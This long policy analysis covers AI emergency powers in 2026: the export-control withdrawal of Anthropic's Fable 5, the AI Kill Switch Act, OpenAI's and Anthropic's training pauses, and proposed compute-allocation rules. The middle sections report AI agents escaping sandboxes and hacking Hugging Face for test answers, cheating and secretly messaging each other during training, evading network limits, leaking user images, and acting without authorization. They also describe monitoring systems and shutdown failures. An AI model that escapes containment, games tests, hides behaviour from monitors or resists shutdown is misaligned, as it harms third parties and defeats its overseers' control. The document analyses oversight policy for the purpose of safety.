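| June 26 | Commerce Department allows a partial return | Off | Cleared for a small group |
| June 30 | Commerce Department lifts the controls | Return announced | Still limited |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores service | On worldwide | Still limited |

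Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On June 26 the department let Anthropic provide it to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). These customers look for weaknesses before attackers find them, so a model that refuses to help with hacking would have been a poor substitute. The FDA made a similar choice at Sturgis when it allowed patients with no alternative to have formula that was too risky to sell in stores. In both cases the authorities could accept more danger because the users were few and known.

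Fable 5 became available to the public again on July 1, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reported that the model returned first to Anthropic's own platforms, and that the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to follow.

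According to RANE (2026), Anthropic also announced that Fable 5 would hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This weakened the product slightly, but it shows that a company can withdraw part of a model's service while keeping the model available. If Anthropic had prepared such an arrangement by June 12, the government might have accepted it instead of a shutdown.

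When the controls ended, Axios could not establish what Anthropic had changed, particularly to keep foreign nationals out (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). The company then relaunched Fable 5 worldwide. This suggests that the government wanted the model offline for other reasons and used nationality mainly as the legal means.

### What customers went through

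Anthropic's customers had no notice. The company published its statement on the day the order arrived and apologized for the disruption. Silicon Valley Bank also closed without warning, but its customers regained access to their accounts on the next business day. Anthropic's customers probably had no claim for their losses under its standard terms.

Hard figures on the damage are scarce. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, but many of them could have used another version of Claude. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own products would have been hit harder. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for every tool, sales platform and code system that called either model, because some software switches to the newest model automatically. A firm could therefore have depended on Fable 5 without anyone there choosing it.

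Opus 4.8 was the obvious fallback because it was already running and customers could reach it through the same company. Fable 5 was new, so many customers had presumably been using an older model shortly before. Changing the model's name in software can take only minutes.

But a business can't always give a replacement model the same job. Greenberg Traurig told clients to check, before switching, whether their internal policies, customer commitments, data-handling rules or industry regulations required a new review. For example, a bank that had tested Fable 5 for a regulated task might have needed to test Opus 4.8 before using it. The firm also recommended recording when access ended and which model took over, and making sure that suppliers had stopped sending requests to a suspended model.

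The fallback probably worked reasonably well for ordinary users, but conditions were favorable. The order named two new models, and the alleged flaw was in the safeguards around them. If the authorities had distrusted Anthropic's older models too, customers would have had to find another company. Nobody needed a receiver or a transfer list, because Anthropic stayed in control and wanted to keep serving its customers.

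### Training could continue

The order restricted access but did not halt training. Anthropic could have started training a larger model on June 13 without violating the order. It could also have moved the chips that served Fable 5 customers to research, although nothing suggests that it did.

The order's only direct effect on development was that Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This may have slowed some research as a side effect of the rules about nationality.

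The order is therefore good evidence on how to withdraw a product but weak evidence on how to stop frontier development. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, according to Axios. This was less disruptive than a withdrawal because nobody else had started to depend on the model yet.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23. Two days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that an AI agent had broken out of one of its internal tests and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would set the rules through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

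The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in the version on Lieu's website, defines a "covered technology" as an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. DHS would calculate this at the market price of cloud computing in the United States, so a developer could not avoid coverage by using its own cheaper chips.

The bill covers a company that meets all of these tests:

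- it runs such a system, or another system that incorporates one;
- it offers the technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar;
- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Under the first test, the bill could also apply to a large software company that builds its products on another developer's model. A laboratory that has never sold anything would fall outside it, however capable its model. Companies that offer their systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

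DHS would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses and the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI for national security, including hacking and biological weapons. It could presumably extend the definitions to a laboratory without customers, although the bill does not require it to.

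### Switches, and what happens to the customers

Within the same 90 days, DHS would have to require covered companies to maintain the ability to stop a model's inference, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The ability to suspend particular accounts is the most useful for keeping a service running, because a company can cut off one dangerous group of users without cutting off everybody. This ability would not have solved Anthropic's problem in June, because the company did not know which users were foreigners.

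DHS would also have to consider asking for a range of responses, depending on how serious and how urgent the danger is. The bill lists these:

- slowing a model down, limiting who can use it or changing how much computing power it gets;
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities;
- suspending it;
- shutting it down;
- moving an operation that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

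The last item describes what Anthropic's customers could do with Opus 4.8. If this had been required in June, a hospital using Fable 5 might have had a tested older model ready and already decided which tasks it could handle. But the bill only requires DHS to consider the list when it writes its rules. The agency could leave backups to customers and still comply with the law.

The protection for critical infrastructure has the same weakness. DHS must consider the risk that a measure could disrupt that infrastructure, but only while writing the rules. An emergency order from the Secretary of Homeland Security must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. A court might read concern for hospitals or power grids into the word "proportionate", but the text ties it to the danger from the model and doesn't mention the harm from losing it.

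TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concluded that businesses would need a second model ready to take over immediately. That is sensible for a large firm but a lot to ask of a small clinic. If many customers of one developer moved to the same competitor on the same evening, the competitor might not have enough chips to serve them.

### The emergency order

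The Secretary could issue an order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or "other structured testing" does not count. Outside testing, there are four kinds of incident:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
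- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last two are very broad. Read literally, they could apply to a coding agent that quietly deletes a failing test to make its work look finished. Nobody would suggest shutting down a major service over that, so the proportionality rule would have to keep small incidents from leading to large orders.

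The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable and tell operators and users, as far as practicable, how it might affect them. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and activity records. DHS would verify compliance, for instance by inspecting the site, and report to Congress. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. A federal appeals court could review the order if the company petitioned within 60 days.

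This is clearly better for the company than what happened in June, when Anthropic received a letter without a detailed explanation. Customers would gain less, because they would still learn of the order only after DHS had issued it. The order would also have no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for bringing a model back, whereas the Abbott decree specified what the plant had to do before each type of formula could return.

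The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations connected with an emergency order. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its models, less than either maximum. For the largest developers, the lower fine might be a manageable expense. DHS could also refer a case to the Attorney General, who could sue.

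### Could it stop a training run?

The bill does not contain the word "training", and the measures it lists are mostly actions a company would take on a running model. It might still apply to development more than this suggests.

It is unclear whether the bill applies to unreleased models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies to systems that companies offer to others, which is a natural reading of the bill's definition of a covered company. But the definition of a covered technology mentions only computing power, so a company that qualifies through one product might have to be able to shut down its unreleased systems too. Developers would dispute this, and the annual rules could settle it either way.

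If the Secretary could order a company to stop all inference of an unreleased model, the model's reinforcement learning would stop too, because it depends on inference. The company would also lose the model as a research assistant, since the bill does not distinguish external inference from a developer's own use. The company could still pretrain its next model. The order "may include" the four listed actions, which leaves some room to argue that the Secretary could go beyond them and stop a training run outright. A court would probably be reluctant to find that power in a bill that never mentions training.

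The larger obstacle is that DHS could act only after an incident, and nothing a model did in tests would count as one. If a company's tests showed halfway through a training run that the model could do something very dangerous, DHS could not yet act. The exclusion for testing has a good purpose, because developers would look less hard for bad behavior if finding it could get their model shut down. But developers learn most of what they know about an unfinished model from tests.

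The Hugging Face case is hard to place on either side of the line because it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. DHS could point out that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agent had left. OpenAI could reply that the bill puts no such condition on "other structured testing." The bill text on Lieu's website dates from July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why the bill fits the incident badly.

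The bill would not have covered the June case either, because the jailbreak came from testers trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody alleged that the model had resisted a shutdown or acted on its own. The bill also would not limit the Commerce Department's use of export controls, so the department could issue another order like the one in June, and neither Anthropic nor its customers would have any of the bill's protections.

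In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when the Democrats take control of the House.

### Other proposals for emergency powers

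Most of the rival federal proposals aim to stop a model before it goes on sale. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in mid-September that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had discussed a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, with a right to challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not yet published any text. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary might be able to make developers prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Neither measure deals with customers of a model already in use. The talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

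*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer, more substantial proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require a license before release. Refusing a license disrupts customers less than a recall, because the model has no users yet, but licensing does not help when a danger is discovered a year after release. The SAFE AI Act would also include emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, objects that the sponsors' outline of the Act does not explain what evidence would meet that standard. It also argues that a shutdown order is only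 "a paper control" if nobody has worked out which other systems it would break. As of early December, Congress had enacted none of the three bills.

Of these measures, California's proposal would restrict AI development the most. Recommendations the state published on November 18 would let it order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and would require companies to prepare verified ways to shut down their models, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A cap could slow frontier development while deployed models stayed on sale, which the June order and the Kill Switch bill would not do. The governor's announcement includes no plan for customers who lose a model in a shutdown.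 The recommendations are not law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

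## OpenAI's August 2026 pause: training stopped, products kept running

The Commerce Department's June order took two models away from customers but did not restrict training. Two months later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training and testing of its most capable models while its products stayed on sale. No authority had ordered the pause, and according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), it was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

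The pause is the closest thing so far to a trial run for an AI bridge company, because OpenAI had to decide which parts of its own work could continue. In the process, it found that some of the most dangerous work was not training.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the Astra model

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments without direct access to the internet. To measure everything the models could do, it turned off some of the safeguards that its products use. The models escaped the sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

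Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but there was no sign that it had altered public models. On July 20, OpenAI traced the break-in to its own test, and it disclosed the connection the next day.

Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, played a smaller part. OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it (OpenAI, 2026). Storing the weights this way is an alternative to running a dangerous model or destroying it.

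The second reason for the pause was Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the break-in. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal safety policy, requires the company to hold back development of any model whose hacking ability reaches a "Critical" threshold until there are suitable safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that threshold, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It later told reporters that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

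### What stopped and what continued

OpenAI described the pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then part of it was over. The two weeks without reinforcement learning had begun in late July, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026).

| Activity | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Research inference that could run code or use tools with internet access | Stopped right after the incident, then restarted piece by piece |
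| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Stopped for two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold, with no restart date |
| Work on Astra and on models specialized in hacking | Much of it paused until it met the strictest security standard |
| Smaller training runs and tests | Continued |
| Other research | Continued |
| Products for customers | Continued |

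OpenAI did not mention pretraining in its account of the pause. The company could apparently have kept pretraining its next model throughout the two weeks, although the later stage, reinforcement learning, would have had to wait.

Customers kept everything they already had. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release new models soon but said the pause would affect later ones, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Customers might therefore notice the pause only months afterwards, when a model arrived late.

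OpenAI also had a strong reason to keep selling. It had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the quarter to June, according to the same report. The company would have found it far harder to choose a pause that also cut off customers.

### Inference stopped before training

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused inference on its frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then also paused reinforcement learning.

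This order makes sense because the break-in happened during a test, when nobody was adjusting the models' weights. If the government had banned all frontier training on July 1 but allowed inference, the test could have gone ahead legally and the attack could still have happened.

The model probably learned to cheat during training, though it broke into another company during inference. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, over one of the training runs behind the research model, the agents increasingly cheated on tasks and sent each other messages they were not supposed to send. The training process rewarded some of the cheating, which may have taught the model to use similar methods in the hacking test.

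Serving similar models to customers was different because OpenAI runs its products with instructions, filters and automatic reviewers that it had not applied to the hacking test. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during such a test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

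That is good evidence for drawing the line between external inference and a developer's own research, as the pacing proposals do. But OpenAI made the measurement itself, and it shows how much the rate fell without giving the remaining rate. Even a rare failure could happen often across ChatGPT's vast number of users, many of whom give models tools and let them run code. A bridge company would therefore need to keep the safeguards running along with the model.

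Research and products were also less separate than the uninterrupted service suggests. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident did not affect customer data or the availability of its products. It has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents, including some in which agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images to the internet, as Kahn reported in September. The research side must have had access to some customer data. A transfer list that moved the products to a bridge company would have to specify who keeps that data, or customers could be exposed to research they have nothing to do with.

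### How OpenAI sorted its research

OpenAI calls each separate job on its computers, such as a training run or a test, a workload. It sorted these in stages.

The pause began with a broad rule that stopped any run able to execute code or reach the internet, whatever its purpose. OpenAI then looked for work it could safely release. Banco de Portugal's rule for Banco Espírito Santo had the opposite default, letting everything through unless an exception applied. OpenAI's default is better suited to danger, because a wrong decision only delays an experiment.

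Next, OpenAI fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way for models to run code. Then it reviewed the workloads individually. Some could resume under the new controls, and others needed changes first.

The standards for restarting rose over the following weeks. Workloads that run code written by a model now need stronger sandboxes. OpenAI has also separated the riskier ones from the internet more thoroughly, so that one breach should not be enough to reach it. Astra work and other work related to hacking must meet the strictest version of these rules. On August 18, some Astra training and testing met them, but a significant number of workloads were still on hold.

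Safety and alignment work moved to the new environments first. The Abbott decree similarly let the Sturgis plant make specialty formula before ordinary formula. That order was easy to check because metabolic formula is clearly different from Similac. Safety research is harder to separate from other research, because it often uses the same frontier models and its results can improve the next product. OpenAI says it is already building many of its alignment advances into its next generation of models. If a regulator let safety work continue during a halt, the company would have a reason to describe as much work as possible as safety work.

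#### Monitoring and its cost

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored what it considered its riskiest work, mainly frontier reinforcement learning and its employees' use of coding agents. It did not monitor the hacking test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

In the new system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the work. A dangerous run could therefore continue for up to an hour after the first detection, even if everything worked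 as planned.

Since August, OpenAI has required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the requirement covers any inference with tools. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference being monitored, though the share varies a lot between workloads.

That is a substantial permanent burden for a company short of chips, but a much smaller one than leaving the work stopped, which is probably why OpenAI could restart so much of it within weeks.

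### OpenAI stops again in September

The safeguards soon failed. On September 20 a research model that was supposed to have no internet access got through a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI announced a second pause five days later.

This pause was broader. It covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, said that all inference for those models had stopped. The two accounts differ on whether researchers could still use the models without tools, but in both, the pause covered at least some inference. OpenAI promised to resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and retesting the system with simulated attacks. It abandoned the training run for the model involved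 and planned a new one with better alignment.

Monitoring had worked better than the shutdown process. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

On September 28 OpenAI also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI had already named persistence as one of the causes of the July break-in, in which agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible.

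### Anthropic's pauses

Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it too had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, traces the decision to two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its clusters by default. It also built a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. A bridge company would need product engineers to keep its services running, so it would compete with security teams for these people.

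Anthropic went further in November without an incident to prompt it. Dario Amodei announced three decisions on November 30 in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights.
- It moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other projects from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference.
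- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using that model for research into more capable ones.

The models already on sale are unaffected, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

The 14-day wait is the most unusual of the three because it restricts research inference directly. Anthropic may finish a model and run it, but for two weeks it may not use the model to help build the next one. This would be hard for an outsider to check, because the same model might fix a billing system one minute and a training program the next.

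### How much time the pauses bought

Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial delay for Anthropic in the AI race, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, instead considers how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive. The AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

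The difference arises because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its scientists can keep experimenting with existing models, so when pretraining starts in January, they may be able to use better methods than they would have had in November.

The 14-day wait does better in the same model. If Anthropic applied it to every new model while AI was speeding up AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock say the delay is short because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

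These figures don't compare the two measures fairly, because Anthropic would repeat the wait with each model and has announced the pretraining delay only once. They also come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. Still, they fit what OpenAI learned in July. Restricting how a developer uses its own models seems to matter more than postponing one training run.

Critics of the pauses think they fall far short. Olle Häggström had compared AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who ought to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks that Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible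 and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

### The companies judged themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic showed that a developer can stop part of its frontier work for weeks without cutting off its customers. Conditions were easy, since each company chose what to stop, kept its staff and could start again whenever it was satisfied. Neither stopped all its development, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out in August.

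The decision to restart looks like the weakest part of this arrangement. OpenAI had restarted too early once before its August pause. In early July its security team found that agents had disrupted a shared system. The team repaired the system and let the hacking tests resume. The people in charge did not know that agents had been using it to communicate, although another team had seen signs of this in late May. The Hugging Face break-in followed within days. A model got out again on September 20, after the August measures.

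OpenAI was judging safeguards it had built itself, and it was under pressure to resume training. It presumably wanted to get these decisions right, since the incidents had embarrassed it and led to a Senate investigation. But people outside the company had little information with which to check its decisions. Some online commenters quoted by Yicai asked what evidence would show that OpenAI had met its own standard. Others wondered whether companies might start using safety pauses to explain training runs that had gone badly.

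Anthropic's account was also hard to judge from outside. In August it said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, and about two weeks later it disclosed its own.

OpenAI brought in two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the July incident, and the research firm Transluce found evidence of a possible attack on a cryptocurrency exchange by an OpenAI agent in September. But studying an incident afterwards is different from approving a restart, which the FDA had to do before Abbott could make ordinary formula at Sturgis. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that pacing should be "predictable, verifiable" across the industry instead of ad hoc. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race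 he wants to slow.

Voluntary pauses also become harder to sustain the longer they last, because of the competitive pressure that *Pacing the Frontier* describes. Companies that agree to slow down together risk antitrust lawsuits. According to TechSpot, Altman's support for Amodei's proposals has already helped prompt one. A pause of two weeks or two months is weak evidence that a company would keep its largest run on hold for two years while a rival pulled ahead.

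OpenAI did not explain in its August posts what the computers from the paused runs did during the pause. They could have sat idle, served customers or been used for other research. The voluntary pause did not require any particular use, whereas a rule reserving computing power for customers would have.

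## A rule that computing power must go to customers

Under the plan that AI Futures Project published in August 2026, the government would decide how developers use their chips. Each leading developer would have to use a minimum share of its computing power to run models for outside customers.

Such a minimum would limit work that a ban on large training runs would miss. According to the research group Epoch AI, final training runs for released models account for a small share of spending on research computing at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Much of the rest pays for experiments, which could continue under a ban on large runs.

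### From a full pause to a partial one

The simplest measure is a temporary pause that also covers models a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring that 100% of computing power go to customers, leaving any chips without customers idle. The plan lists two weaknesses: companies could generate training data early and store it, and human engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models. AI Futures Project regards the pause as a stopgap and estimates that if the United States halted alone, Chinese developers would catch up in about a year.

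The next measure would let some development continue. For example, companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else.

OpenAI's pause raised the problem of how a regulator can tell safety research from other research. The plan would require companies to publish their results so that the regulator doesn't have to. A company that used its safety share to make its models more capable would pay for all the computing and then give the results to its competitors. It would also have to publish its code, with exceptions agreed beforehand, such as code that reveals how a model is built.

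Too much openness could make the research less useful, because a company might keep its best methods out of any experiment it had to publish. The plan would therefore start the safety minimum at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the arrangement worked. The government would also measure how capable the models were becoming and adjust both minimums.

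A different measure would let companies use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. With the nine-month wait, the public would usually get a model before its developer could use it to build the next one, and any chance for the model to sabotage that work would come later. The group recommends choosing either this rule or the 70/25 split. One reader of the plan objected that it is hard to say when training ends.

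The group would ideally limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible takeover by AI, and the company would have to keep that chance below, for example, 1% a month. This would take much more preparation and depend on the assessors' judgment. But the group thinks a fixed share of computing power gains most of its extra time too early, while models are still relatively weak, and that a risk limit could gain more of it later.

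### One million chips

The table applies the 70/25 rule to a developer that uses one million chips and compares the result with how OpenAI and Anthropic divided their computing in 2025, assuming that they divided chips in the same proportions as spending. One million is realistic, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers each had the equivalent of 0.6 million to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025.

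| Use | Split like OpenAI's in 2025 | Split like Anthropic's in 2025 | 70/25 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 500,000 | 400,000 | 700,000 |
| Published safety research | Part of the row below | Part of the row below | 250,000 |
| All other research and training | 500,000 | 600,000 | 50,000 |

OpenAI's split was only roughly even. Anthropic's is based on figures that Epoch AI compiled, with $4.1 billion spent on research computing and $2.7 billion on inference. The customers' share had been growing before anyone proposed a rule. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI reportedly spent $4 billion on training and research computing and $1.8 billion on inference, so less than a third of that spending went to serving customers.

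The rule would cut ordinary research by 90% or more, but the real effect would be smaller because some safety research also makes models more capable. AI Futures Project counts this as another 5% of computing power, the equivalent of the developer still having 100,000 chips for ordinary research. A developer that began with 500,000 would lose four-fifths of its research capacity.

The remaining 5% may be too little to cover even misuse filters and idle chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a method for reporting how companies use their chips and illustrates it with an invented company. That company uses 4% of its computing for filters that check for misuse, and another 7% is idle because of spare machines, breakdowns and newly installed equipment. In the million-chip example, these would take 110,000 chips, more than twice what the rule leaves over.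 A workable rule would have to apply only to chips in use and count the filters as part of serving customers. If the filters didn't count, a company could make room for research by weakening them.

A fixed percentage also amounts to more computing power as the company grows. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to analyst Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, 5% is about $2 billion a year, half of what Anthropic spent on all its research computing in 2025. If spending quadrupled again, 5% would be about twice that 2025 research spending. The government could lower the percentage over time or set a maximum number of chips, which the plan lists as a possible variation.

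It is uncertain whether customers would want so much extra service. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, mainly because it had to buy expensive computing at short notice. That suggests the company was short of chips. But price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off its revenue growth, and prices would probably fall further if every leading developer moved several hundred thousand chips to customers at once.

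The rule would also have to define whose chips count. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models from their own data centers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the model's developer may be unable to move those chips to research. If a developer could count them toward its 70%, it might comply without moving any of its own chips away from research.

### Telling serving from training

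**Workload records** are the natural starting point, because the company already has to assign every job to particular chips. Dean and Larsen propose that each company record all its computing in one database, including each job's type, who started it, which chips it used and for how long, and whether its results feed into training. AI programs and people would then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. The company would publish totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as harmless. An outside auditor would check the result.

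The weakness is that the company writes the records. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail under the pressure to cheat during a real slowdown, but that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, the error in the example could be 60,000 chips, more than the 50,000 (5%) that the 70/25 rule leaves for other work. Such an audit could easily show whether a company had cut its research from 500,000 chips to about 50,000, but not whether it had used 5% of its chips or 10%.

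**Network traffic** is harder to fake. Pretraining spreads one model over thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange updates. Answering a customer usually takes a small group of chips, with mostly text passing in and out. An auditor could measure this traffic with network taps, which observe the data moving between machines. Taps should be good at catching pretraining but much worse at catching reinforcement learning, because a model attempting a task uses chips in much the same way as a model answering customers. They could also expose customers' private data, although the plan mentions technical ways to reduce this risk.

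**Customer accounts** can help with that gap. Each outside request comes through an account, so an auditor could compare the largest accounts with invoices and payments, then contact the customers. To hide 50,000 chips of research this way, a developer would need invented or cooperative customers who appeared to pay very large bills. The check is weaker for free services, which have no invoices, and OpenAI alone has around a billion users. Some business contracts also forbid the developer to keep customers' conversations, so an auditor would see how much text went through but not what it was about.

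**Inspection** would combine these checks. AI Futures Project wants auditors to work inside the companies with nearly as much access as employees, and thinks whistleblower interviews might be enough if penalties were harsh. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several outside organizations, who would monitor measurements including how it allocates computing power.

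This access is probably the most reliable of the four methods, because an insider can ask why a job exists. It is also the easiest to lose. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's plan said that a company can cooperate while audits are little burden, then restrict access when an audit threatens its training. Another reader replied that bank examiners have a legal right to enter, which a bank cannot withdraw.

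The group thinks inspectors inside the companies would be enough for a rule within the United States. It expects an agreement with China to need stronger tools, such as network taps or modified chips that can only do inference, because a government could tamper with equipment in ways a company probably would not.

### How customer service could still feed development

**Reinforcement learning** consists largely of inference, but the plan counts only inference for outside customers toward the minimum. Dean and Larsen likewise classify the model's practice attempts as internal inference, along with the developer's own coding agents. A developer might get around this by paying an outside firm to run the attempts as a "customer" and send back the graded results, so the plan would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data. That would stop the obvious version of this workaround, but auditors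 would need a definition of AI-generated data, since so much ordinary text and code now comes from AI.

**Answers to customers** can also become training material. When a programmer accepts one suggested change and rejects another, the AI company learns which was better. The plan would forbid companies to train on customer data or anything else they save while serving customers. Dean and Larsen would count any service to customers that feeds into training as capabilities work, even if the company paraphrases the conversations first. An auditor could search the training data for customers' text, but paraphrasing would make it hard to find. Companies would also still have the stored conversations when the rule ended, so the government might have to make companies delete them.

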